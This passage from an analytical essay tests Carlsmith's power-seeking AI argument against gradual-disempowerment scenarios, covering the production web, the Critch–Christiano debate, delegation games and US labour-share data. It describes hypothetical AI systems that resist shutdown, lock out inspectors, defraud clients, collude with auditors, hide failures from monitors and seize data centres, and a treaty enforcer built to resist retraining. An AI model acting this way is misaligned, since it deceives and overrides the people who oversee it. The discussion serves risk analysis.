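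The rival is a much better counterexample to step 4 than lost skills, because competition is a reason for the loss to last, and that reason does not weaken with time or depend on any fault in the AI. The loss is still not certain to be permanent, since people might one day agree on a treaty.

### Owners order their systems to block the reform

In the last version, the country has no dangerous rival, but the owners of its largest firms stand to lose a lot of money from the reform, so they tell their AI systems to stop it. The systems file lawsuits, fund opposing candidates, move profits abroad and write articles predicting mass poverty. When inspectors come to disconnect a data centre, security robots lock the gates, and the government abandons the reform.

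Here, AI systems do resist. Step 3 assumes that any such resistance goes against their designers' intentions, but these systems are following orders. Whether they are misaligned depends on what their designers wanted:

- The developers may have built the robots to obey their owner in everything. Locking the gates is then intended behaviour, and the robots are not misaligned.
- The developers may have wanted the robots to obey only lawful orders, while training taught them to obey every order. Locking the gates is then unintended, and the fault lies in the robots' objectives. This could count as misaligned power-seeking, even though the owner benefits most.
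- The developers may never have considered what a robot should do if its owner and an elected government disagreed.

Carlsmith discusses the last problem in a footnote. Designers may have no intentions about how a robot should react to an asteroid impact, for instance, because they never thought about it. He suggests asking in such cases whether they *would* have wanted the behaviour. This test works for asteroids because nearly all designers would want roughly the same thing, but it works less well for a dispute over who should run the country, where a developer's answer may depend on who its customers are.

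He also assumes that AI systems which resist being shut down "by appropriate channels" are generally doing something unintended. In this dispute, the owner, who has the password, and the government, which has the law on its side, both claim to be the appropriate channel.

The premises do not cover the case, at least when the designers wanted complete obedience. Carlsmith says this almost directly when he excludes from his estimate scenarios in which AI systems "empower human actors in the wrong ways".

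A government could give similar orders. Kulveit and colleagues think states might use AI to predict unrest and suppress it before it puts pressure on them. Police systems could find a protest movement's organisers while it still had twenty members, and nobody else would learn that an attempt had failed. People might then seem content for generations, as in the version where nobody tries.

However, a defender can object that as long as owners or ministers still give the orders, this is a human oligarchy and not the disempowerment of humanity. The objection is serious but may not hold for long. Suppose an owner tells her systems in year sixteen to protect the company from seizure, then dies in year forty without heirs. A trust managed by AI inherits the company, and the systems keep following her last instructions. They are still doing what their designers and owner intended, but no living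 person can cancel those instructions.

### What the reply gets right

The reply is correct about systems that encourage dependence to serve their own goals, and about systems that refuse to return power when the people entitled to it ask. This holds even though people gave these systems their power voluntarily. A takeover could begin with thousands of sensible decisions to delegate and become visible only when somebody tried to reverse one.

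The reply fails when competition or other people prevent those who handed over influence from taking it back. Step 4 would be true only if people wanted their influence back and could agree on it, knew how to use it or had time to learn, could withstand the losses involved, and faced no opposition from other people who command obedient AI systems. Carlsmith's premises do not guarantee any of these conditions.

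A defender could still argue that permanent disempowerment without any misaligned power-seeking would be rare, because no important system could ever begin to resist human control. If the chance of such resistance were 10 per cent in each decade, the chance of a century without it would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The 10 per cent is invented, but almost any constant risk adds up over centuries.

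Whether premise 5 covers the loss of power depends on when the resistance begins. If people could still have recovered until then, the resistance made their loss permanent, and premise 5 could cover it. If competition had already removed every realistic way to recover, the misaligned systems would only be reinforcing a loss that was already permanent. Carlsmith's argument also stops at 2070, so it would not count power-seeking that first appeared a century later.

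A government could test which obstacle it faced by holding a drill each year in which it returned one tax office to human staff for a month. If the AI system withheld files, that would be a sign of power-seeking. If it cooperated but the staff could not cope, the government would need to train more people. A drill would not reveal how a rival country would respond to a full reversal, or what owners would order if they felt threatened. Officials would also learn more about their staff than about the AI, because a misaligned system might cooperate during the drill and wait for a better moment to resist.

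## Whether a firm or state run by AI counts as a power-seeking agent

Even if a drill showed that every AI system in a company hands back its work when asked, the company as a whole might still be trying to gain power. A second reply on behalf of the six premises is therefore that someone who checks only individual systems in the invented country may miss the misaligned agent. That agent could be a firm or ministry made up of many well-behaved systems, in which case Carlsmith's premises might cover gradual disempowerment.

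### Agents that consist of many parts

Carlsmith gives this reply a good start. He allows that an agentic planner may consist of many interacting systems, none of which plans, and that advanced capability may belong to several systems together. His main example is an automated chief executive with four modules:

- One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings.
- Another writes plans that should do well on that prediction.
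- A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical.
- The last divides a plan into tasks and assigns them to other systems.

None of the four modules has the goal of maximising earnings within the law, but together they pursue it with strategic awareness. Designers deliberately built this system to plan, but Carlsmith adds that modules could also start to behave like an agent by accident if they interacted in unexpected ways.

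His test for planning is whether a system behaves enough like a planner that we can predict its actions from its objectives. Companies often pass this test. If a shipping company wants higher earnings and learns in January that a canal will close in March, we can predict that it will book other routes in February.

The four modules also show how a firm could be misaligned even if none of its parts is. Suppose the second module proposes buying every newspaper in the region. The first correctly predicts higher profits, because fewer reporters would investigate the company's accidents. The third correctly predicts that the judges would approve, because companies often buy newspapers. Every module has done its job, and an engineer who tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong, but the company has gained power over public opinion that its designers never wanted it to have.

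Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, give another reason to treat an AI-run firm as a single agent. They propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. An AI manager would hold a digital key that authorises the corporation's actions, and could give other systems limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Whatever the manager's goals, it would need money and computing power to achieve them, so it would have a strong reason to give broad authority only to systems that shared its goals. Corporations whose managers chose badly would waste their assets on conflicting projects and go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to pursue coherent goals, even after new AI systems have replaced all the original ones.

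Arbel and colleagues predict that a corporation's goals will match those of its top AI managers, though such corporations do not exist yet. The prediction supports the reply less than it seems to. If it is right, a misaligned corporation will usually have a misaligned manager, and premise 4 could cover that manager whether or not firms are agents. Treating the firm as an agent matters mainly in cases like the newspaper purchase, where the firm as a whole has a faulty objective that none of its parts has.

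### When a firm stops being human

An early footnote in Carlsmith's report limits the reply. He counts agents "constituted in central part by human agents" as human, including nations, corporations and parent-teacher organisations, but adds that this does not make them harmless. An oil company that bribes ministers is seeking power, but it falls outside the six premises, which are about AI. In another footnote he explains that a corporation without people would be different, because human abilities limit today's corporations and human values guide them.

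The words "in central part" leave open how many people a corporation needs to count as a human agent, and in which jobs. A company that keeps replacing its staff with AI must therefore become an artificial agent at some point, but Carlsmith does not specify when. For example, a haulage company with 1,000 posts might automate them over ten years while lobbying throughout against a law to break up large hauliers.

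AI could run a company even if people filled 900 of its 1,000 posts, which would make the company look clearly human and its lobbying look like ordinary corporate politics. The 100 AI systems might hold every post from chief executive to depot manager, while the 900 people drive and load lorries. Those people would be carrying out plans they had no part in making, although they could still go on strike.

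If half of a company's workers are people and half are machines, the proportion is almost no help in classifying the company as human or artificial. People might set the strategy while machines drive the lorries, or the other way round. It would be reasonable to call the company human in the first case and artificial in the second, but only because of who decides its goals.

At 0 per cent, the company is artificial, unless its owners count as part of it. An owner who reads the plans every month and rejects some of them still has a good deal of control. If she only collects the dividends, the lobbying is power-seeking by AI, and it is misaligned if the designers did not want the company to interfere in politics.

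The law's supporters have faced the same opponent for ten years, but the six premises could apply to its lobbying only towards the end of that period. People may not notice when they begin to apply. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, companies make one department at a time more efficient, without planning to automate completely.

What premise 5 can count depends on when the company stopped being a human agent. If it won most of its influence before then, the premises leave out most of what it did. The vague boundary therefore matters here, although many distinctions are useful without a sharp one.

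How often people change or reject a company's plans would be a better measure of whether the company is artificial than how many people it employs. By this measure, a manager who signs 400 contracts a day hardly counts as human control, and a haulage company with 900 employees could already be artificial.

### States

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases AI-run states might become "totalitarian, self-serving entities" that optimise for their own survival and power, which is very close to describing a power-seeking agent. If one planning system used a country's budget, police and army to keep the regime in place, the state would pass Carlsmith's test as easily as a firm would.

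Few states are so unified. In the invented country, separate AI systems collect taxes, pay benefits and direct the police, and no system plans for all of them. If each does its own job well and citizens lose influence as a result, it is hard to say what the state as a whole is trying to achieve.

It is also hard to say what a state's designers intended. The people who wrote its constitution may have died long ago, and they wanted it to keep some kinds of power, such as by resisting invaders. An AI-run state would be doing what they intended if it defeated a military coup, but not if it ignored an election result. A state that made it slightly harder every year for new parties to register would be a much less clear case.

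*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) treats human institutions and AI as separate sources of danger. It classifies scenarios in which nearly everyone dies according to who intended to kill: states, institutions, individuals, AI itself or nobody. In its example of a dangerous institution, people still run the robotics companies. If those companies no longer employed anyone, Critch and Tsimerman would face the same boundary problem as Carlsmith, because the companies could be classed as either institutions or AI. In the scenario where nobody intends to kill, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve.

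### The production web

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies the risks AI poses to whole societies, includes a more detailed story of this kind. Technology companies sell "management assistants" that recommend profitable decisions, and managers discover that the software can do almost all their work. Firms that insist on keeping human workers fall behind, until nearly every firm has automated or closed.

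In a scenario described by Critch and Russell, automated firms tend to deal with each other because it is faster. Eventually, firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply each other with everything they need, forming a closed loop that Critch and Russell call a "production web". At first, people enjoy cheap goods and generous severance pay. But the web can run without them, and in the end it uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen they depend on.

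The web would need objectives of its own to be a misaligned power-seeking agent. Each company in it has objectives, which Critch and Russell describe as a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status that the software learned by imitating human business leaders. Size and market share are close to power, so premise 4 might cover individual companies if their designers did not want them to expand in this way. (Researchers disagree about whether aligning each company's AI with its owners would prevent the disaster.) But it does not follow that the web has an objective, because it is a pattern of trade among companies that may try to put each other out of business, as two steelmakers might.

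The web would also need to plan. Suppose ten of its factories, each with a different owner, draw cooling water from the same underground source. Each factory that pumps more earns an extra $5 million now but lowers the water level, which later costs each of the ten $2 million. It therefore gains $3 million from its own decision, whatever the others do. If all ten pump more, each earns $5 million but loses $20 million, leaving it $15 million worse off.

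An agent that planned for the whole web of companies would leave the water alone. Ten competing companies would probably pump it, so treating the web as a single planner would give the wrong prediction. The companies could avoid the loss by setting up a council to ration water. If the council later planned their investments too, the web would start to look like an agent.

Finally, the web would need designers whose intentions it went against. Several competing companies wrote the management assistants, and another AI program later upgraded them, but nobody designed the web. Critch and Russell observe that when people build many AI systems with different objectives, there may be no well-defined "creator's intent". They class the story as "diffusion of responsibility", in which no single group is mainly accountable for the technology. All of humanity would have objected to the result, but whether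 AI is good for the world is a much broader question than whether a system went against its designers' intentions.

The premises could still cover the version of the ending in which the automated companies fight people who try to shut them down. Premise 5 can cover the combined power-seeking of separate companies, so the web of companies would not itself have to be an agent. In another version, people leave the companies running because they depend on them to survive. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees until they can no longer digest anything else, and then have to protect the trees. If no company does anything to cause or preserve people's dependence, the premises do not cover this version.

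### Nobody builds an economy

Another reason premise 3 is hard to apply to the production web is that it compares how hard it is to build aligned and misaligned systems. This comparison makes sense for the automated chief executive, because engineers could sell a basic version or spend another year adding checks that would catch the newspaper purchase, and a company's board could decide which to buy.

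Carlsmith expects safety to be difficult partly because it is an extra requirement on top of making something work. For example, it is easier to write an email program than a secure email program. This assumes that someone is trying to make a product work and can decide whether to meet the extra requirement. Nobody designs an economy and chooses to release a dangerous version because a safe one is harder to finish.

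Some of his other reasons also apply to economies. He worries that people will not understand systems much more capable than themselves, and auditors in the production web learn little because the companies leave few records that people can read. He also worries about mistakes too severe to learn from, and there is no second economy to experiment on. He expects trouble from systems that deceive the people testing them too, but this reason doesn't apply to economies because nobody tests an economy before using it.

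Governments do design parts of an economy, such as competition law and auctions for radio frequencies. A defender could therefore rewrite premise 3 to say that rules that keep people in charge are much harder to establish than rules that do not. The revised premise may be true, but it is a claim about politics, and Carlsmith's 40 per cent estimate for the original premise is no guide to its probability.

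### Processes that do not depend on who carries them out

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch had already found a way to describe such cases without treating an economy as an agent. He discussed processes that tend to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out each step, such as a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one friend, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times and the group will still arrive.

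Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, wrote in a comment, as tkgilbert, that such outcomes depend more on roles, like producer and consumer, than on particular firms. He would try to understand these outcomes by asking whether a market has monopolies, unions or effective regulators.

Critch told three versions of the production web story. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies instead of losing business to digital currencies. Humanity dies out in all three because competition keeps rewarding faster production. Aligning or closing a single company would not stop the process.

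Critch explained the extinction in two ways. First, many agents caused it through their combined behaviour, with none mainly responsible. Second, competitive pressure gradually pushed people out of control and then out of existence. He considered the explanations compatible, like chemical and biological accounts of the human body, but they suggest different remedies. Designers could give every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside, or governments could reduce the competitive pressure. Carlsmith's premise 5 resembles the first explanation but covers only misaligned power-seeking.

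Critch advised against calling these processes agents because he thought it would cause more confusion than it was worth. For readers who still wanted to, he suggested informally defining such an agent as a process that has a boundary cutting across those of the agents carrying it out, and that tends to continue if someone interferes with one of those agents. A market could count as an agent under this definition.

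A market would not count as a power-seeking agent on Carlsmith's account. He denies that forest fires are planners, even though a fire will keep spreading after firefighters put out one part of it. A market is a harder case because the people and firms in it plan and prices reflect their expectations, but nobody has compared the possible futures of the whole market and chosen one.

Culture is even less like a planner. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and some of this text ended up in the training data of later AI models. Models from other companies could then behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The personality did little harm, but it spread without anyone planning it. Calling Sydney a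 power-seeking agent would not help explain its spread, and developers who wanted to prevent it would do better to change how they trained their models.

The reply therefore works for a single autonomous firm that pursues profit by gaining power in ways its designers did not want, and for a state whose central planning system turns against its voters. It does not work for a market or a culture that has no plan, even if people lose just as much influence.

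This difference affects what a government can do. Arbel and colleagues point out that the law could confiscate a misaligned corporation's assets or close it down. A few firms in the invented country might deserve this. But labour's share of income fell there because thousands of firms had the same reasons to automate. If a court closed the most aggressive firm, its customers would go to the next most aggressive.

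## Whether aligned AI systems would prevent gradual disempowerment

A defender of the six premises can accept that people *could* lose their influence without any power-seeking by AI, but argue that in practice they wouldn't. If researchers solved alignment, everyone from voters to chief executives could have a loyal and very capable AI adviser. The advisers would warn people in time and help them act together. For example, closing one aggressive firm would not stop the others from automating, but the firms' owners might all agree to stop if they could see where automation was leading. On this view, gradual disempowerment would happen mainly where alignment had failed, and premise 3, which is about how hard alignment is, would cover most of the risk.

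This reply is a prediction about what well-advised people would do, and it doesn't require broadening any of Carlsmith's definitions. Researchers were already arguing about the prediction in 2021.

### One person delegating, or many

In their 2020 report, Critch and Krueger sorted delegation by how many people and how many AI systems it involves. A shopping street could contain all four kinds:

- One person and one system: a shop owner lets an AI system order her stock.
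- One person and many systems: she adds systems for prices and staffing, which have to work together.
- Many people and one system: all the shops share a delivery system, and every owner wants the first delivery.
- Many people and many systems: every shop has its own systems, which compete for the same customers.

Solving alignment for one owner and one AI system does not solve it for many owners and many systems. A landlord and a tenant with perfectly loyal AI negotiators will still disagree about the rent. Critch and Krueger wanted people to be able to understand, instruct and control the systems they delegate to. With one owner and one system, it is clear who needs these abilities. With 10,000 owners, each may be able to stop their own system while nobody can stop what the systems do together.

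Carlsmith did not explain why he would feel so much better if researchers solved the case of one person and one system, but Paul Christiano defended a similar view at length in a debate with Critch in spring 2021.

### The debate between Critch and Christiano

The debate began in the comments on Critch's post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which told the story of the production web. Critch suggested that changing the competitive process around AI systems might even be easier than aligning particular systems, just as it can be easier to talk a whole group of friends out of going to a restaurant than to talk one of them out of it.

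Christiano asked which decision in the story a loyal AI system would have made. Competition explains why automated companies produce a lot, but not why the proceeds stop reaching their shareholders. A loyal AI chief executive could run a company as efficiently as any rival and still pay its owners. If food or oxygen were running out, it would tell the board, and it would have good reason to seek a solution with the other companies.

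Critch replied that by then the board would have stopped holding the necessary meetings. At first the AI chief executive would meet regularly with the board to check that its plans matched what the board wanted. The board would notice that these meetings made the company slower than its rivals, and would tell the AI to act without them. The AI might warn that its decisions would match the board's wishes less well, and the board would tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would want the others to stop doing this, but none would manage to arrange it.

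Christiano considers a system clearly misaligned if it serves people's real wishes only while they are checking. But a board that stops meeting could end up with either of two systems. One keeps trying to work out what the board would want, but makes more mistakes because it has less guidance. The other uses its freedom to pursue production for its own sake. Critch's argument needs the first, because only then is competition at fault. His story mostly describes the second, with companies whose true objectives come from software trained on productive business practices, so Christiano is right that alignment would prevent the story as Critch told it.

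Critch could still tell a better version, because he thinks of alignment as a matter of degree. Suppose each handover of a decision preserves 99.99 per cent of what people wanted, and the losses multiply. After 10,000 handovers,

0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

so only 37 per cent would remain, and after a million handovers almost nothing would. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way. If a system is aligned well enough to notice and repair its own remaining faults, the losses need not multiply at all. Critch doubted that researchers could count on this.

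They also disagreed about how quickly competition would punish people for keeping their values. Christiano imagined a world in which people reinvest 99 per cent of their income on average, while one group reinvests only 95 per cent and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Simple compound growth gives an even smaller loss:

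10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

On these numbers, looking after people would cost the group little, because it would still keep about 69 per cent of its original share after more growth than the world has ever seen.

However, the calculation includes only what people spend. If they also insist on making the investment decisions, their wealth may grow more slowly. Suppose a small group earns 8 per cent a year because people approve its investments, while everyone else earns 10 per cent. After 50 years the economy would have grown only about 117-fold, but the group would have 40 per cent of its original share. A loyal AI system could close that gap by investing for the group without asking for approval. The group would then keep its share of the wealth. It would also keep its influence if it could still change the system's instructions and understood enough to know when it should.

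Carl Shulman, another researcher who took part, thought governments would step in. Major powers already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that unregulated competition was likely to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. Only a handful of states would need to agree, and Shulman compared their position to avoiding nuclear war, where leaders fear for their own lives, rather than to cutting carbon emissions. He warned that this could change if AI allowed small firms and countries to match the great powers.

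Critch was less confident. He estimated a chance of at least 10 per cent that two or more cultures would lose control of AI by competing with each other and that humanity would die out this century as a result, compared with about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single power. In his account, no single step is alarming enough to bring the leaders together. Part of one country adopts slightly more ruthless business practices, the country grows faster, and its rival copies the practices to keep up. By the time the danger is obvious, the people who benefit from the practices are in charge on both sides.

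Shulman's argument therefore works best for a visible threat of extinction. It is weaker for relative disempowerment, in which people get richer while they lose influence. In that case the next step would not kill the president, so an honest adviser could not warn her that it would.

### A story in which people delegate everything

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), in which AI systems come to run factories, invest people's savings, design weapons and build other AI systems. People can no longer follow the details, so they judge the systems by results.

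The early failures are easy to recognise. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from the city say all is well. People respond sensibly by penalising any system whose fraud they later discover and by adding more cameras, satellites and audits. This teaches the systems to make sure nobody ever sees a problem. In the end, machines seize the sensors and data centres, replace the records with "images of optimal news forever", and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

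Until its ending, the story looks very much like gradual disempowerment. But Christiano said that every machine in it is misaligned, because each one looks for plans that people will approve of in hindsight, whether or not the plans are good for those people. The seizure of the data centres is misaligned power-seeking, so Carlsmith's premises can cover it. Christiano did not think the story especially likely. He wrote that alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse in the story than he expected in reality.

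Two earlier episodes in the story are better tests of the reply about loyal advisers. In one, people are frightened by how fast everything is changing, and they still understand enough to shut the new factories down. No country can do this alone without accepting "military irrelevance", and AI systems can show leaders good forecasts of what would happen if their country stopped and China did not. A perfectly aligned adviser would presumably give the same forecast. The leaders already have the warning they need, but it doesn't help them because they have no agreement with China.

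In the other episode, people train AI watchdogs to warn them of dangers. The more sceptical watchdogs always report a problem they can't explain, and the others always say there is no problem, so people learn to ignore them all. Christiano counts these watchdogs as misaligned, since an aligned one would explain the risks to people as well as it could. But a watchdog that says whatever its training rewarded is not necessarily trying to gain or keep power. It could be practically PS-aligned, which is all Carlsmith means by alignment in premise 3.

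This is a serious problem for the claim that premise 3 covers most of the risk. People could rely on their AI advisers only if researchers solved intent alignment, so that the systems tried to do what people wanted. Engineers could achieve the narrower aim of premise 3 and still produce many systems that flatter people but don't seek power. If people lost their influence because of bad advice from such systems, alignment in the broad sense would have failed, but premise 4 would still be false.

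### Whose adviser it would be

*Gradual Disempowerment* responds that each AI system can follow its instructions while the incentives of society as a whole drift away from what people want. Kulveit developed this argument further in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), a post about how people had reacted to the paper.

He compared some reactions to a shell game, in which a swindler keeps moving a pea between cups. Someone who hears that people will lose their economic power says that the state will redistribute income. When she hears that the state will need people less, she says that culture and democratic institutions will protect them. When she hears that culture may drift too, she looks for an economic solution. Each answer is reasonable alone, but AI makes the economy, the state and culture less dependent on people at the same time.

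Other people, especially alignment researchers, told Kulveit that aligned AI would solve the problem in future, or that everyone was doomed anyway. He conceded that better thinking might solve this problem, as it might any other. But he asked how people would get a superhuman adviser loyal to them. A powerful company or government would probably have built it, after years of weaker AI making that institution less dependent on people. The institution would also influence what the adviser was aligned to.

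Suppose a bank gives every customer a free AI adviser designed to give honest advice about saving and borrowing but to stay out of politics. A customer asks whether she should support a law that would require banks to keep human loan officers, and the adviser declines to answer. It has told no lies and has done what its designers intended, but it has not helped her resist the loss of her influence. She would be better off if she could buy an independent adviser, so it matters a great deal whether people have that choice before they need it.

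In the forum discussions of the paper and of Kulveit's post, several readers doubted that everyone would become powerless if AI systems were aligned. One argued that people would not need to coordinate to prevent it, because shareholders and board members want to keep their own power and would vote against any arrangement that took it away. An owner could let AI make all her investments and still keep the right to dismiss it.

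This is a strong objection to the idea that *no* human would be in charge, but it offers much less reassurance to people who own nothing. A commenter on Kulveit's post who made a similar argument expected "a few very augmented humans" to determine much of the future. Another replied that obedient AI would still need a wise owner, and that great power tends to change what people want. Either way, most people would have lost their influence, though to a human oligarchy rather than to AI.

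Another reader asked why societies had not already abandoned the many people who don't work, pay taxes or buy much. One answer was that those who do take part in the economy care about their relatives and friends. That protection would weaken if the economy no longer needed people. The same reader noted that human institutions have shown both care and neglect, so history doesn't settle the question.

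Others thought that power would become concentrated or that AI would improve too quickly for a gradual process to matter. Kulveit largely accepts the point about speed, since his argument applies mainly where no sudden takeover comes first. One alignment researcher admitted that they could not refute the argument, but planned to keep working on alignment because it was much clearer what to do there. That is a good reason to choose a project, but it doesn't make gradual disempowerment a smaller problem.

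### Two firms with loyal advisers

A simple game shows what loyal advisers could achieve. Suppose two supermarket chains, Alder and Birch, each earn $100 million a year while people make their important decisions. If only one delegates those decisions to AI, it cuts costs, takes customers from the other, and earns $130 million, while its rival earns $60 million. If both delegate, competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers, and each earns $100 million again.

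Each chain has a single owner, who values being in charge at $20 million a year. In other words, she would give up that much profit to keep people in control of her firm. Adding this to the profits of a chain that keeps its human decision-makers gives the following values, in millions of dollars, with Alder's first:

| | Birch keeps people in charge | Birch delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps people in charge** | 120, 120 | 80, 130 |
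| **Alder delegates** | 130, 80 | 100, 100 |

The invented country and its neighbour faced the same prisoner's dilemma. Each chain does better by delegating, whether or not the other does, so both delegate and get 100. If neither had delegated, both would have got 120.

Now give each owner a loyal adviser. It might tell her that she is underestimating what she would lose, perhaps because she hasn't considered how hard it would be to take control back. If she values control at *V* million dollars a year, keeping people in charge is worth 100 + *V* when the other chain does the same, and 60 + *V* when the other chain delegates. Comparing these with 130 and 100 gives three cases:

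| Value of control to each owner | Her best choice | What an adviser could usefully do |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Delegate, whatever the other does | Help to arrange a binding agreement |
| $30 million to $40 million | Do the same as the other | Assure her that the other will keep people in charge |
| More than $40 million | Keep people in charge, whatever the other does | Make sure she knows what control is worth |

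Good information can therefore be enough. If the advisers convinced both owners that control was worth $35 million, each would keep people in charge as long as she trusted the other to do the same, and a phone call might be enough to establish that trust. Shulman's leaders are in the bottom row, because they would give up almost anything to avoid being killed. The boards in Critch's account are in the top row, because each gives up only one more meeting.

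Information helps less when many people share the loss from each decision. Suppose 1,000 owners would each pay $5 billion a year to live in a society that people run, and each firm that delegates removes a thousandth of that value for every owner. Leaving aside control of her own firm, an owner who delegates loses $5 million and gains at least $30 million in profit. A loyal adviser that calculated this correctly would tell her to delegate. If all 1,000 owners followed the same advice, each would lose $5 billion.

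With only two firms, delegating would cost each owner $2.5 billion, so neither would do it. This supports Shulman's emphasis on a handful of powerful states. A government can make one rule for all 1,000 firms, so the owners should ask their advisers to help them get a law passed. States would then face the same difficulty, because they also compete with each other, though there are far fewer of them.

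### Agreements and their limits

Advisers could also help people make agreements. In the original game, where control is worth $20 million, an agreed penalty of more than $20 million a year for delegating would lead both chains to keep people in charge. The advisers could work out the terms, watch for cheating and perhaps let each other inspect how they make decisions. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who joined the 2021 debate, suggested that even if the first aligned systems were bad at cooperating, people could ask them to design better ones. Critch wanted researchers to study bargaining between AI systems before then, since competition might cause harm first.

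But somebody has to enforce the penalty. Two supermarket chains that secretly agreed not to cut their costs could be breaking competition law, an obstacle Critch mentioned. Their agreement would also need to include every rival, because a third chain that delegated could undercut them both.

The advisers can't change what a firm gains by delegating when its rivals don't. An agreement only adds a penalty for delegating, and that penalty has to grow as AI improves. If better AI raised the profit of a chain that delegated alone from $130 million to $170 million, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million. An adviser that is loyal to its owner also isn't necessarily loyal to her agreements. If Alder's owner asked her adviser for a legal way around the penalty, it might find a very good one.

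Loyal AI advisers can also be wrong. Critch's post describes a "flash war", in which two countries prepare to retaliate automatically against any attack, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. One participant in the debate imagined AI advisers recommending such a policy in good faith because they and their governments overestimated the AIs' skill at military strategy. A critic replied that leaders would be unlikely to hand over so much control to systems that were so bad at forecasting. That seems right if leaders can test their advisers, but nobody can test advice about nuclear war under real conditions.

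States could try to make it impossible to cheat on a treaty. Forecasters have imagined the United States and China having their AI systems jointly design a new one, built above all to enforce the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. This could solve the coordination problem, since neither country would have to trust the other. But people could never overrule the system, even though its purpose would be to keep them from losing control to AI. A safer enforcer would refuse orders from either government alone but obey orders they gave jointly, so people could still correct a bad treaty.

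## Evidence that delegation is, or is not, weakening human influence

Loyal advisers and treaties matter only if people could lose influence by delegating. Kulveit and colleagues made several claims that researchers can already check, using data on work and wages, records of chatbot conversations, persuasion experiments and the history of countries that depend on oil revenue. Most of the recent data comes from the United States.

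It is easy to read too much into this data. If a firm lets an AI system approve invoices, it has delegated, but its owners keep their influence as long as they can change what the system does. If they lose that influence, they might still recover it. Evidence of delegation, of lost influence and of a permanent loss would look something like this:

| | Delegation | Lost influence | Permanent loss |
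|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI systems place orders, hire staff or invest money without approval. | Workers, customers and owners object to what firms do, and nothing changes. | Firms try to put people back in charge, with enough time and money, and keep failing. |
| Culture | AI systems decide what people read, watch and hear. | Ideas spread even though most people who meet them reject them. | People who want other sources of ideas can no longer find or create them. |
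| State | AI systems settle claims, issue fines or award contracts. | Governments ignore votes, protests and strikes more often, and pay no price for it. | One elected government after another orders a reversal and fails. |

### Use of AI at work

In late 2026, a quarter of US workplaces used AI, according to a Census Bureau survey cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In the survey, 28.2 per cent of workplaces expected to use AI within six months. More than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms already used it.

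Employees use AI very unevenly. In August, Gallup found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it every day. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 adults that summer. Only 9 per cent of workers said that AI saved them eight hours a week or more, and this group accounted for more than half of all hours saved.

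Much of this use is not delegation. An employee who asks a chatbot to shorten a report still decides whether to send it. In Kemp (2026), *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, frequent users told Gallup that they spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in their mental effort. People who had handed over their decisions would probably have noticed one. A Census Bureau working paper, summarised in The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, supports the same conclusion. About two thirds of the firms that had adopted AI by early 2026 mainly used it to support work that people did, and only 2 per cent reported cutting jobs because of it. The site credits its summary to "AI-Assisted Editorial Staff", which is a reason for some caution.

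The adoption figures don't show what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make, because a workplace counts as a user whether it lets AI sign contracts or correct spelling. Kulveit and colleagues recommended tracking that share, which would be more useful to know.

### Wages and layoffs

Labour's share of income is much easier to measure, and in the United States it has reached a record low. The official figure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, covers businesses outside farming, although news reports often describe it as a share of national income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) instead reports pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. On that measure, 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

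However, most of the fall in workers' share of national income came before modern AI. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts the peak of the official series at 66.2 per cent, in 1960. The share was still 63.9 per cent in early 2000, according to Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, and since 2010 it has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 per cent. Workers have lost 11 percentage points since 2000, so they had probably lost roughly 7 to 10 of them before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Economists disagree about the causes. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation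 and changes in how businesses record their income.

The decline could still weaken workers' influence, whatever caused it, but it has averaged about 0.4 percentage points a year since 2000, compared with 3 points a year in the invented country. The latest quarterly drop was 0.9 points, in a quarter when corporate profits rose by 9 per cent, but one quarter is too short to show a new trend. The money has also gone to shareholders, who are people, so the decline has changed which people have influence more than how much influence people have in total.

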